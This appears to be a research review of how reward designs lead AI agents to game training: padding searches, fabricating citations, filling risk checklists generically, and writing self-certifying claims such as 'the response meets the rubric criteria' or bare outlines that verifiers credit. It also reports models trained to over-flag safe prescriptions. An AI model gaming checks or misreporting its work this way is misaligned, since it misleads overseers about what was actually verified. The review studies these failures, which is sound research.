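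A new search need not be relevant to the decision. An agent that signs with a defective supplier after eight distinct searches and sixteen distinct page readings earns 0.5, even if all 24 calls concerned the supplier's history and offices. In the supplier example, an agent that always signs without such padding averages about 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.90, while a careful agent with no redundant calls earns 1.1. Padding raises the average for always signing to 0.98 and cuts the careful agent's lead from 0.20 to 0.12.

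Padding can raise the reward even when the answer is right, because ρ is the share of calls that are redundant. An agent with four redundant calls out of ten gets a reward of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. If it adds ten new but pointless calls, the redundant share drops to four out of twenty, and the reward rises to 0.9.

Agents trained with the labelled reward were more accurate than those trained with the usual one on all four search benchmarks that Singh and colleagues compared. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 64.8% on one benchmark, from 43.2% to 50.0% on another, and by 1.8 and 0.9 points on the other two. The agent also wrote far more, averaging 14,500 tokens (word fragments) per question instead of 5,500. The gain could come from better-chosen searches or simply from more of them. To tell which, researchers would have to compare the labelled reward with one that lengthens the search without labelling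 it.

### Charging for surplus searches

Tang and colleagues tried to reduce over-searching with a fixed penalty per search. The number of searches dropped sharply, but accuracy was lower than with the answer reward alone, and training collapsed around step 250. A fixed penalty also becomes outdated as the model learns to answer more questions without searching. In their runs, the share of these questions rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

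The paper's method, SAAS, sets the penalty for searching separately for each question. The model attempts each question eight times, four with the search tool disabled and four with it enabled.

- If at least two of the four attempts without search are correct, the question counts as needing no search, and every search costs 0.05.
- If none of them is correct but at least one attempt with search is, the question counts as needing search. The agent then pays 0.05 only for searches beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used.
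- In the remaining cases searches are free.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so an agent can't reduce it by guessing wrong. Training begins with the answer reward alone, and the penalty starts only once accuracy has stopped improving. When Tang and colleagues skipped that first stage, a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy dropped from 45.8% to 40.9%.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, SAAS cut the average number of searches per question from 2.94 to 0.97, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 48.7%. SAAS therefore avoided about 130 searches for each additional wrong answer, which is a good trade-off for trivia but possibly a very bad one for work on contracts. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points on questions that require a single fact and 2.3 points on questions that combine several. On HotpotQA, one of the multi-fact datasets, it fell from 57.6% to 53.6%. The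 3-billion-parameter model instead lost more accuracy on single-fact questions.

Differences of this size may be partly chance. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.7% and then 43.0% when the threshold for "needs no search" rose from two correct attempts to three and then four. This was unexpected, because a higher threshold should penalise fewer searches and so protect accuracy. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to a less stable training signal, but accuracy may also vary by a few points between training runs.

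### Checks that matter only in rare cases

SAAS judges after the fact, one question at a time, whether a search was needed. A supplier check is different because the agent can't know in advance which supplier is defective. The check is worth making because of what it might have found, even if it found nothing.

Suppose that only one supplier in fifty is defective, but a defective one costs the firm 3,000. Signing blindly is worth 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 3,000 = 38 on average, and checking first is worth 98, so the value of information is 60, the same as in the original example. Under the SAAS rules, suppose the right decision earns a reward of 1. For a sound supplier, the attempts without search all correctly result in signing, so the check counts as unnecessary and reduces the reward by 0.05. For a defective supplier, the check carries no penalty and turns a wrong decision into a right one.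 The agent that checks averages 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.951, and the agent that signs blindly averages 0.98, so training would remove a check worth 60 per contract.

On these averages, training keeps the check if more than one supplier in 21 is defective. But GRPO, the algorithm Tang and colleagues use, rescales rewards within each group of attempts, as Lin and colleagues describe. Attempts on a sound supplier differ only by the 0.05, and rescaling makes that difference count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer on a defective supplier. If nothing else varies between attempts, training then keeps the check only if more than half of all suppliers are defective, so it would remove the check in the original example too. With the answer reward alone, attempts on sound suppliers would all have earned the same reward, and attempts on defective suppliers would have earned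 more with the check.

Question-answering agents are less prone to this problem because they can often tell from a question how obscure its subject is, and so can learn when to search. An agent comparing two suppliers with equally polished websites may have no such clue.

Measures of over-searching have the same bias. Tang and colleagues count a search by the trained agent as redundant if the model's own answer to the query agrees with the documents it retrieved. By this measure, SAAS reduced redundant searches in the 7-billion-parameter model from 15.4% to 6.3%. But the same measure would count every inspection that confirms a supplier is sound as redundant. Singh and colleagues use a somewhat more lenient reward, which credits one cross-check per claim and treats any further checks as redundant. Their labels would still count a third source against the agent, even though it might be worth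 consulting when the whole contract depends on the claim.

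## What happens when agents are rewarded for citing sources

An agent can fake a citation more easily than a logged search, because it writes the citation itself. Naboulsi provides the most detailed evidence on how training affects invented citations, in a study of language models that had no search tools and had to cite from memory.

Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any answers. The 900 questions are split evenly among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions concern well-known works, a third concern real but obscure works (cited between 2 and 49 times), and a third concern works that do not exist, so any citation for them is made up. To confirm that the made-up works did not exist, Naboulsi checked each title against four databases and discarded any that closely resembled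 a real one.

Twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training, answered the questions. They come from three openly available series: OLMo 2 and two sizes of Tülu 3. The first checkpoint in each series is a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The second is saved after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and the third after training on ranked pairs of answers. The fourth is the finished release. Naboulsi calls all but the base models post-trained.

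Every checkpoint saw each question under four prompts:

- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation
- the question with a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, without any mention of sources

This produced 43,200 answers. An answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is invented, and an answer without citations counts as clean.

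### Asking for citations

When the prompt asked for citations, the share of fabricated answers from post-trained models rose from 39.5% to 68.9%. Among the three base models it fell from 15.8% to 2.5%, mainly because they mostly stopped citing anything. Naboulsi later repeated the analysis with three more checkpoints, including one base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose share rose from 47.8% to 71.7% for reasons nobody has explained. The reliable finding is therefore the rise in post-trained models. In the statistical model, the effect of asking for citations differed between post-trained and base models by 47.8 percentage points with twelve checkpoints and 41.5 with fifteen.

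The request for citations might have raised the fabrication rate simply by making models write longer answers, which have more room for references. The prompt for three paragraphs tests this. Post-trained models given that prompt fabricated references in 47.1% of answers, well below the 68.9% under the citation request, so most of the rise came from the mention of citations.

Part of the effect still comes from the number of citations. Across all twelve checkpoints, answers averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt asked for them and 0.97 when it asked for length, and each extra citation is another chance for fabrication. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the request for citations raised the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. With the number of citations held fixed, that ratio fell to 2.28.

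The rates for each kind of question, with base and post-trained models combined, show how much depends on the prompt:

| Works asked about | Question alone | Citations requested | Longer answer requested | Uncertainty preferred to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16% | 45% | 14% | 11% |
| Obscure | 29% | 51% | 30% | 8% |
| Nonexistent | 55% | 61% | 68% | 14% |

In Naboulsi's tests, asking models for citations nearly tripled fabrication even for well-known works with plentiful real sources. Telling the models they could admit uncertainty reduced fabrication everywhere. A due diligence checklist that accepts "no source found" as a complete entry would give an agent similar permission. However, Naboulsi tested only prompts, and an agent trained to fill in the entry might respond differently.

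### When the fabrication appears in training

Fabrication rose steeply over the course of post-training. For obscure works, the statistical model estimates an increase from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in finished ones (8.1% to 44.8% with fifteen checkpoints). The raw rates over all questions and prompts show where most of the rise happened:

| Series | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished release |
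|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning added between 19 and 31 points. This fits poorly with the theory that models learned to fabricate because raters liked answers that looked well sourced, since nobody rates the model's own answers at that stage. The people who chose the example answers may have preferred ones with references, but the study has no data on that. Preference training, which uses rankings of answers, added another 12 to 16 points, and the last stage added almost nothing.

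Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise fastest for obscure works, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it, and an invented one would pass with any evaluator who doesn't check. But it rose about as fast for obscure works as for well-known ones. The twelve-checkpoint analysis had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so its failure to find one is weak evidence against the prediction. The larger analysis had an 83% chance and found a slight difference in the opposite direction, which is moderately good evidence against it.

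### Three explanations for invented sources

Naboulsi hypothesized that training had rewarded models for looking well sourced. The preference model described earlier supports this. It preferred post-trained output 86% of the time, but 52% of the time when both answers had the same number of citations. Its only inputs were the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible their author names and venues looked. Naboulsi fitted it to Tülu answers and tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo answers, each with one answer from the base model and one from the finished release.

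Naboulsi concludes that format and plausible names add almost nothing, but there is very little evidence for this. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. In the other 48, the preference model favored the finished model's answer 38 times, so it may well have responded to appearance too.

It's also unclear how far the result applies to human raters. Half of the preference model's 14,400 training answers came from post-trained models, and the paper mentions no human ratings of them. If the training simply labelled the post-trained answers as better, the 86% shows that heavy citing distinguishes post-trained models in both series, but not that people reward it.

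A different explanation is that models invent sources because they can't recall real ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue on statistical grounds that some errors of this kind are to be expected. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out and must have seen them often enough to remember them. The paper shows that after initial training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Titles of obscure works are much like birthdays. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong.

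Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training doesn't remove the errors. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. The researchers therefore want the main benchmarks to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty, and doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would be enough.

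The earlier supplier rubric creates the same incentive by awarding 2 points for at least three independent sources. An agent that has found only two gets no points for that line if it stops there, and 2 points if it invents a third and nobody checks. Suppose the verifier looks up the sources in one memo out of ten. If it only withholds the points when it finds an invented source, inventing one still earns 1.8 points on average. Stopping at two scores better on average only if the penalty for being caught exceeds 18 points.

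Poor recall fits part of Naboulsi's data. When the prompt contained only the question, fabrication rose from 16% for well-known works to 29% for obscure ones and 55% for nonexistent ones. But the fabrication rate also changed a great deal when the prompt changed, and changing the prompt doesn't change what a model remembers. Poor recall can explain why a citation is wrong, but not why the model gives one instead of leaving it out.

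The remaining explanation is instruction-following. Post-trained models do what a prompt asks more reliably than base models do, and a model that tries to supply two citations but can't look anything up will invent some. This accounts for the effect of the request and for the large jump at supervised fine-tuning, which teaches models to follow requests. The three-paragraph prompt can't rule it out, because a compliant model would follow a request for length as well as a request for citations. Instruction-following accounts less well for the 39.5% of fabricated answers to the bare question, although a model might take a question about a court case as a request to cite one.

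Naboulsi also looked for signs of fabrication in the smaller Tülu model's internal activations. Given one invented citation and one real one, a simple classifier using these activations ranked the invented one as more likely to be fake 89% of the time. A classifier trained to separate true from false statements in general did no better than chance on citations. Naboulsi cautions that neither result shows that the model knows a citation is fake.

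The study's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right because instruction-following explains most of the results at least as well as reward does. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary the reward during training. They could train two copies of one model on the same prompts, rewarding one for every citation and the other only for citations that exist. If only the first copy invented more citations, the reward would be responsible, since both copies would have received the same instructions. For developers, the two causes often occur together anyway, because a rubric line that demands three sources is both an instruction and a reward criterion.

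The rates are less certain than the differences between them. The study is a preprint with a single author, who also labelled every citation in the human checks. By those labels, the language model that judged the citations caught 78% of the fabricated ones and was wrong on about a fifth of those it flagged as fabricated. It also became stricter partway through the run, flagging 37% of citations before the change and about half afterwards, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. A test found no sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others. The study didn't test any proprietary models.

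### Real sources that do no work

Naboulsi had planned to separately count a second kind of failure, citing a real work for a claim it doesn't support. The judge never reported one because its instructions were to check only that the work existed. An agent that cited real but irrelevant documents would have had a perfect score.

Agents with a search tool seldom need to invent a source, so this kind of citation matters more for them. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to recent models from the four companies. Only 1% to 2% of the cited web addresses were made up. This figure can't be compared directly with Naboulsi's rates, which count answers and come from older models without search, but having pages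 to cite presumably helps a lot. Even so, Naboulsi cites work by Magesh and colleagues (2025) in which legal research tools with access to a case database hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

Amani and colleagues split the answers into individual claims and had a language model check each claim against the pages the search returned. The citation next to a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. Some of the other claims had support in a page cited elsewhere in the answer. Another 14% to 53% had support only in pages the agent retrieved but never cited, and at least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page.

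The unsupported claims were also the least accurate. For ChatGPT, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent citation and 3.33 for claims supported only by uncited pages. In that last group, the citations understate the evidence the agent had. An overseer who judges an answer by its citations alone will therefore overestimate the evidence for some claims and underestimate it for others.

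Amani and colleagues compared texts after the fact, so they couldn't tell whether an agent had taken a claim from the page it cited or written it from memory.

One experiment tested whether searching improved the answers by rerunning the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, this time with search turned off. GPT-5.3-chat had searched on only 140 of the 1,000 prompts, and its factuality on those fell from 3.50 to 2.81 without search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had searched on 825, and its factuality rose slightly without search, from 3.29 to 3.41, while its completeness fell from 3.47 to 3.30. A language model gave these scores, and human raters came within one point of it only 67% to 77% of the time, so the small differences for Claude may not mean much. A log showing searches on 825 prompts would still look impressive, even if the searches left accuracy about the same.

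The agents also tended to cite websites that were more popular than the average result in their searches. Amani and colleagues treat popularity as a sign of authority. But when an agent investigates a supplier, the decisive document could be a filing on a small local court's website, and a memo that cites a national newspaper instead would look better sourced. These findings do not show that rewards cause such habits, because the study observed finished products and not their training.

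### Paying only for sources that support the answer

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent's failure that would not be caught by checking whether the cited sources exist. The question described a spy who had helped a journalist research a novel, and asked for the journalist's nationality. The agent never identified the spy, but guessed "American" and cited two genuine web pages about an American journalist who writes spy novels. The correct answer was Australian.

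Zhang and colleagues designed a reward, called Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, that gives no credit for citations like these. It is meant for puzzles with several linked clues. One of them describes a city known for its stone buildings that was once a country's capital, then a bus depot in that city, the highway near the depot, and a scenic road that was once part of the highway. It asks which body took over the road in the early 1970s. Before training, a language model splits each puzzle into single statements with placeholders for the unknown names, such as "E1 was once the capital of a country". Each statement then has to pass three checks:

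1. The agent's final answer must name every unknown in the statement, so here it must say that the city is Kingston, Ontario.
2. The pages that the agent cites must support the statement once the names are filled in. A judge model reads only text that the agent retrieved from those pages, so an invented address contributes nothing. At most 20 addresses count, which limits padding.
3. The statement must be connected to the final answer. Two statements are linked if they share a name, and a chain of such links has to lead to the answer.

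Let r be the share of statements that pass all three checks, and let y be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = (1 − α) y + α y (r / r_max),

where r_max is the highest r among the attempts at the same question, and α sets how much the citations count. Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.3. A correct answer without any supported statements earns 0.7, the best-supported correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing however many sources it cites.

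They trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters and compared them with models rewarded only for correct answers. On questions that all the larger agents solved, the agent rewarded only for answers cited 3.5 pages per question, down from 3.8 before reinforcement learning, and the number of its statements that passed all three checks fell from 4.5 to 4.0 out of about ten. With the citation reward, the figures rose to 4.3 pages and 5.2 statements. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was also higher than with the answer reward, by 5.1 points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger one. These gains grew to 8.0 and 6.0 points when the agents could process twice as much text as in training.

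Removing parts of the reward shows which of them matter. These are the smaller model's average accuracies over the four benchmarks, with the longer text limit:

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 28.7% |
| Full citation reward | 36.6% |
| Without the connection check | 31.9% |
| Citation reward for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Without the connection check, the agent learned to game the rubric by finding things that fit single statements but had nothing to do with its answer. It might describe some other stone-built former capital. When wrong answers could also earn the citation reward, accuracy was slightly below that of the model with no citation reward. Zhang and colleagues explain that early in training, when few attempts succeed, a wrong but well-cited answer can score above its group's average, so the algorithm reinforces it. Raising the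 weight α from 0.3 to 0.5 also lowered the average, to 32.4%. They don't report repeated training runs, so gaps of a point or two may be chance, but the drop from 36.6% to 27.1% is probably too large to be chance.

### Supported, connected and still idle

In these puzzles, unlike in most decisions, every clue can rule out a wrong answer. If Kingston had never been a capital, it would be the wrong city. Evidence for a clue is therefore nearly always relevant to the decision, so rewarding supported clues comes close to rewarding useful inquiry. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this structure and may not carry over directly to open-ended questions, where some requirements go unstated.

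In the supplier decision, the supplier is known from the start, and the open question is whether to sign. Suppose a language model wrote the statements for that memo and included "the supplier was founded in year E1" and "the supplier's head office is in city E2". An agent that names the year and the city and cites the company register passes the first two checks. It also passes the third, the connection check, because every statement about the supplier shares the supplier's name. That check is useful in a puzzle, where the agent might be writing about the wrong city, but a memo full of trivia about the right supplier passes it easily.

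The checks also can't show whether the agent would have answered differently if a page had contradicted it. One example that Zhang and colleagues present as a success raises this doubt. An agent trained with the citation reward answered the spy question correctly. One clue said that the spy's husband had blown his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers, but the agent found an article in which an old acquaintance recognised him in Shanghai. Its reasoning noted the mismatch and continued, "but we can cite that". The agent responded to evidence that didn't fit by adding a citation, though it may have been right not to worry, because its final answer described the article accurately and the other clues pointed to the same couple.

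This reward can even favour citing over checking when an agent can't put enough effort into both. Suppose one agent always signs and uses all its effort to support statements like the founding year, all of which pass. It is right about four suppliers out of five, so its average score is 0.8. Another agent makes the real check and has no effort left for the statements. It is always right but scores only 1 − α, which is 0.7 when α = 0.3, so training would favour the agent that signs blindly. The careful agent scores higher only if it can also support more than a third of the statements, or if the developer sets α below 0.2.

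## What happens when agents are rewarded for listing risks and meeting checklists

A risk list is even easier to fake than a citation. A verifier can look up a source and find that it was invented, but has no grounds to reject "the supplier may face legal disputes" because it is true of every company.

A rubric turns such statements into points. Let w be a criterion's weight, which is negative for something the answer should avoid, and let g be 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

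R = [Σ₊ w g + Σ₋ |w| (1 − g)] / Σ |w|,

where Σ₊ adds up the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ those with negative weights, and Σ all of them. R lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a developer scores supplier memos with the rubric below. One agent does no research and writes that suppliers can face lawsuits, cash shortages, late deliveries, quality problems and cyberattacks, and that the firm should get legal advice before signing. Another agent reads the inspection report and writes that a third of the valves failed under pressure, that a customer is suing over them, and that the firm should not sign.

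| Criterion | Weight | Generic list | Specific memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists at least five risks | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mentions litigation risk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions financial risk | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Recommends legal advice before signing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Names a risk that doesn't apply to this supplier | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 4/10 = 0.4 |

The generic list even earns the points for avoiding irrelevant risks, because each of its risks applies to any supplier. The memo that would have saved the firm 300 gets less than half the reward.

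### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how training on rubrics affects answers in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, which answered from memory. In each field, they ran the training once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but took no part in the training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both. The panel members agree with human experts about as well as human graders agree with one another.

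Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

| Field | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

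By the end of training with the weak verifier, at least about two thirds of the new credits were mistakes. This count is conservative because a credit counted as a mistake only if all three judges rejected the criterion. In medicine, the rate for larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Some of the rise may reflect that real improvements had run out. A verifier with a constant error rate keeps giving some credits by mistake, and these make up a larger share of new credits once the answers stop getting better. But the answers also got somewhat worse. With the weak verifier, the score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, halfway through training, then slipped to 0.277, which was still above where it started. With the strong verifier,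 it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The experiments also show that a model can score much higher just by seeing the checklist. Before any training, the panel gave the model's medical answers 0.25 on average. With the rubric in its prompt, the same untrained model scored 0.75, higher than it scored without the rubric at any point in training with the weak verifier. Many criteria state the fact that the answer should contain, so the model could meet them without knowing more medicine. An agent that can see its diligence checklist could likewise complete much of it without investigating anything.

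Mahmoud and colleagues use this effect to decide when to stop training. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely the same model would be to write them without it. In every run, that likelihood closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. With the weak verifier, the training reward could not be used to tell when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or nearly the end.

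### How verifiers give credit by mistake

Language models sorted the 53,447 mistaken credits by cause. The supplier examples here are invented.

- In 36.0% of cases, the verifier gave full credit for part of what the criterion required. A memo might mention a lawsuit but not its effect on deliveries, although the criterion requires both.
- In 34.6%, it read something into the answer that wasn't there. The memo says that the supplier's finances need attention, and the verifier credits it with reporting an overdue loan.
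- In 29.4%, it matched too loosely. Most of these cases, 21.1% of the total, were mere matches of topic, as when the criterion requires the failed pressure test and the memo says that quality problems are possible.

A developer can't keep generic lists from earning credit just by writing specific criteria, because a weak verifier will accept a mention of the general topic in place of the specific finding. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same, which suggests that a better verifier makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

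### When the verifier is right and the answer is still worse

The problem would also have remained with a perfect verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare medical answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

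Without the rubric, the judges also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one, partly explain this. That is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against a model whose answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the untrained model's. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the questions are a more likely cause, because the model never trained on those rubrics and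 these judges never saw them.

The training rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, which Mahmoud and colleagues call *presence-based* criteria. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or other unwanted content. A developer can easily list what an answer should mention but cannot list every way it could go wrong.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
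|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List of several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Among the content criteria, those a model can meet with a stock phrase improved most, and those that require specific statements improved least. A typical disclaimer criterion requires the answer to recommend seeing a healthcare provider, which is the closest these data come to a generic risk warning. The share of disclaimer criteria met more than doubled, but the safety rating did not improve. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this exploitation, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues point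 out that boilerplate could meet these criteria, but they don't report how many of the added disclaimers were boilerplate.

Longer answers also contained more mistakes. When a model's answer to a given question met more presence-based criteria, it tended to make more claims and more wrong claims, but the proportion that were wrong hardly changed. If the same is true of risk lists, a list of forty risks will contain about four times as many false alarms as a list of ten. Reviewers may investigate the false alarms, but they will more likely learn to ignore the list.

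These are correlations from single training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with more weight on errors, which would have tested whether the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline.

### Changing the checklist during training

Generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many questions, so a model that finds one easy way to meet them earns points on all of those questions. "Lists the main risks" would be another such criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such criteria harder to exploit by randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each training step.

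They first trained without this remedy, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and tested the model every 20 steps on questions from a different collection. A stronger judge graded the same answers. In science, the stronger judge's score for their largest model (8 billion parameters) peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600, while the training reward averaged 94.8% over the last 200 steps. In medicine, the score fell less, from a peak of 31.2% to an average of 28.2% late in training.

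Randomly leaving out about half the criteria raised the late average from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. This slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The peaks were about the same whether or not criteria were left out, and all were higher than these late averages, so stopping at the peak would have helped more. But to notice the peak, the developer would have to run the stronger judge often enough, and it costs twenty times as much per word. Leaving out criteria at random also can't help much when nearly every criterion in a rubric rewards a mention, because the remaining criteria still reward mentions.

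Other papers change the rubric itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups checklist items into dimensions and requires all the items in a dimension to be met together. In a supplier rubric, naming a risk might then earn nothing unless the memo also gives the evidence for it. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training begins.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

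A model can also earn points by saying that it has met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a model trained on science questions in two stages. The model first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. It then went through reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the verifier.

One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The trained model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The verifier gave this response full marks. A model trained by another method wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

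After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers. Wang and colleagues had the same verifier regrade the flagged answers, with instructions not to credit mere claims of correctness or compliance and to quote the text that met each content criterion. The average score of all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422, and to 0.404 once the researchers discarded credits with missing or empty quotations. Because the unflagged answers kept their old scores, the regrading alone lowered the flagged answers' scores by about 0.54 points on average.

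Most of the inflated credit disappeared when the same verifier model was told to look for evidence. A developer could give the same instruction during training. Wang and colleagues used it only to regrade, so it is unknown whether a policy trained this way would learn to supply the content or find another way to earn undeserved credit.

Their own method replaces the imitation stage. The model writes its own answers, and the larger model supplies the probabilities it would have given to words at each point. After reinforcement learning, the phrase search flagged 1.7% of this model's answers, and regrading those lowered the average score from 0.894 to 0.889. That small drop is weak evidence of honest answers, because regrading so few could have lowered the average by at most 0.017. A separate test provides a better comparison because GPT-4o-mini graded every answer, under similar instructions.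 The new method also scored higher there, but by a smaller margin, with scores of 0.735 against 0.682 for models with 3 billion parameters and 0.829 against 0.815 for those with 7 billion.

The model may have picked up self-praise from the answers it imitated, whose author had been told to maximise the score. Wang and colleagues dropped that instruction in another run, and the model used a different trick. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote an outline with instructions to discuss performance and provide a numerical example. The verifier gave it 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

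An agent writing a supplier memo could easily use two tricks to appear diligent. It could simply claim compliance, as in "All material risks have been reviewed," or include an instruction, such as "assess the supplier's financial stability," that a hurried verifier could mistake for a completed assessment.

### A completeness check that every verdict passed

Some developers put a fixed check, rather than a judge, between an agent and its decision. *Evaluation Theater* (2026) tested such a check in a simulated security-operations pipeline with eight frontier models. The check measured whether the agent's structured output fully addressed the evidence, and was supposed to block incomplete verdicts.

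The models changed their verdicts in 193 trials, for legitimate reasons in 144 and because of social engineering (manipulation by someone who wanted a different verdict) in the other 49. All 193 received a perfect completeness score, and the gate never blocked anything. In some cases a model wrote down a correct suspicion and then changed the verdict anyway.

The paper also proposes an index based on the content of the output. Given a legitimate change and a manipulated one, the index ranks them correctly about 93% of the time. So the records contained useful information that the gate did not use.

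The simulation used finished models that nobody had trained to pass the gate. It shows that complete records can accompany bad decisions even without a reward for completeness. If a developer had used the gate's score as a reward on these trials, the models would have learned nothing from it, because every attempt would have earned the same reward.

### Experiments that reward naming risks

The closest direct experiment is *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to read a patient's profile and a proposed prescription, mark which of 17 risk categories applied, and call the prescription safe or unsafe. The 5,001 cases are synthetic, with labels based on drug references, so the reward could compare each marked risk with a known answer. The reward penalised missed unsafe prescriptions more than false alarms.

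Rewarding models for naming risks made some of them flag far too many safe prescriptions, even though the correct answers were known and false alarms were penalized. All 12 models had first learned from worked examples. Adding the reward helped 10 of them catch more unsafe prescriptions, but 7 of the 12 also raised more false alarms. ShieldGemma-2B caught 98.4% of unsafe prescriptions, up from 95.3%, but its false alarm rate rose from 15.4% to 40.1%. Qwen3-4B's false alarm rate fell from 24.6% to 12.9%, but it caught 95.5% of unsafe prescriptions, down from 98.4%.

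Khosravi and colleagues also found that a written checklist can improve decisions. They used examples instead of a reward to teach the models to write down the patient-specific evidence for each category before marking it. False alarms fell in 9 of the 12 models. Supplying the check ready-made in the prompt didn't have this effect in control tests, so the benefit probably came from the model working through the evidence itself.

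In this task, marking even one risk makes the verdict "unsafe". A supplier memo, by contrast, can list twenty risks and still recommend signing, so padding the list has no effect on the decision.

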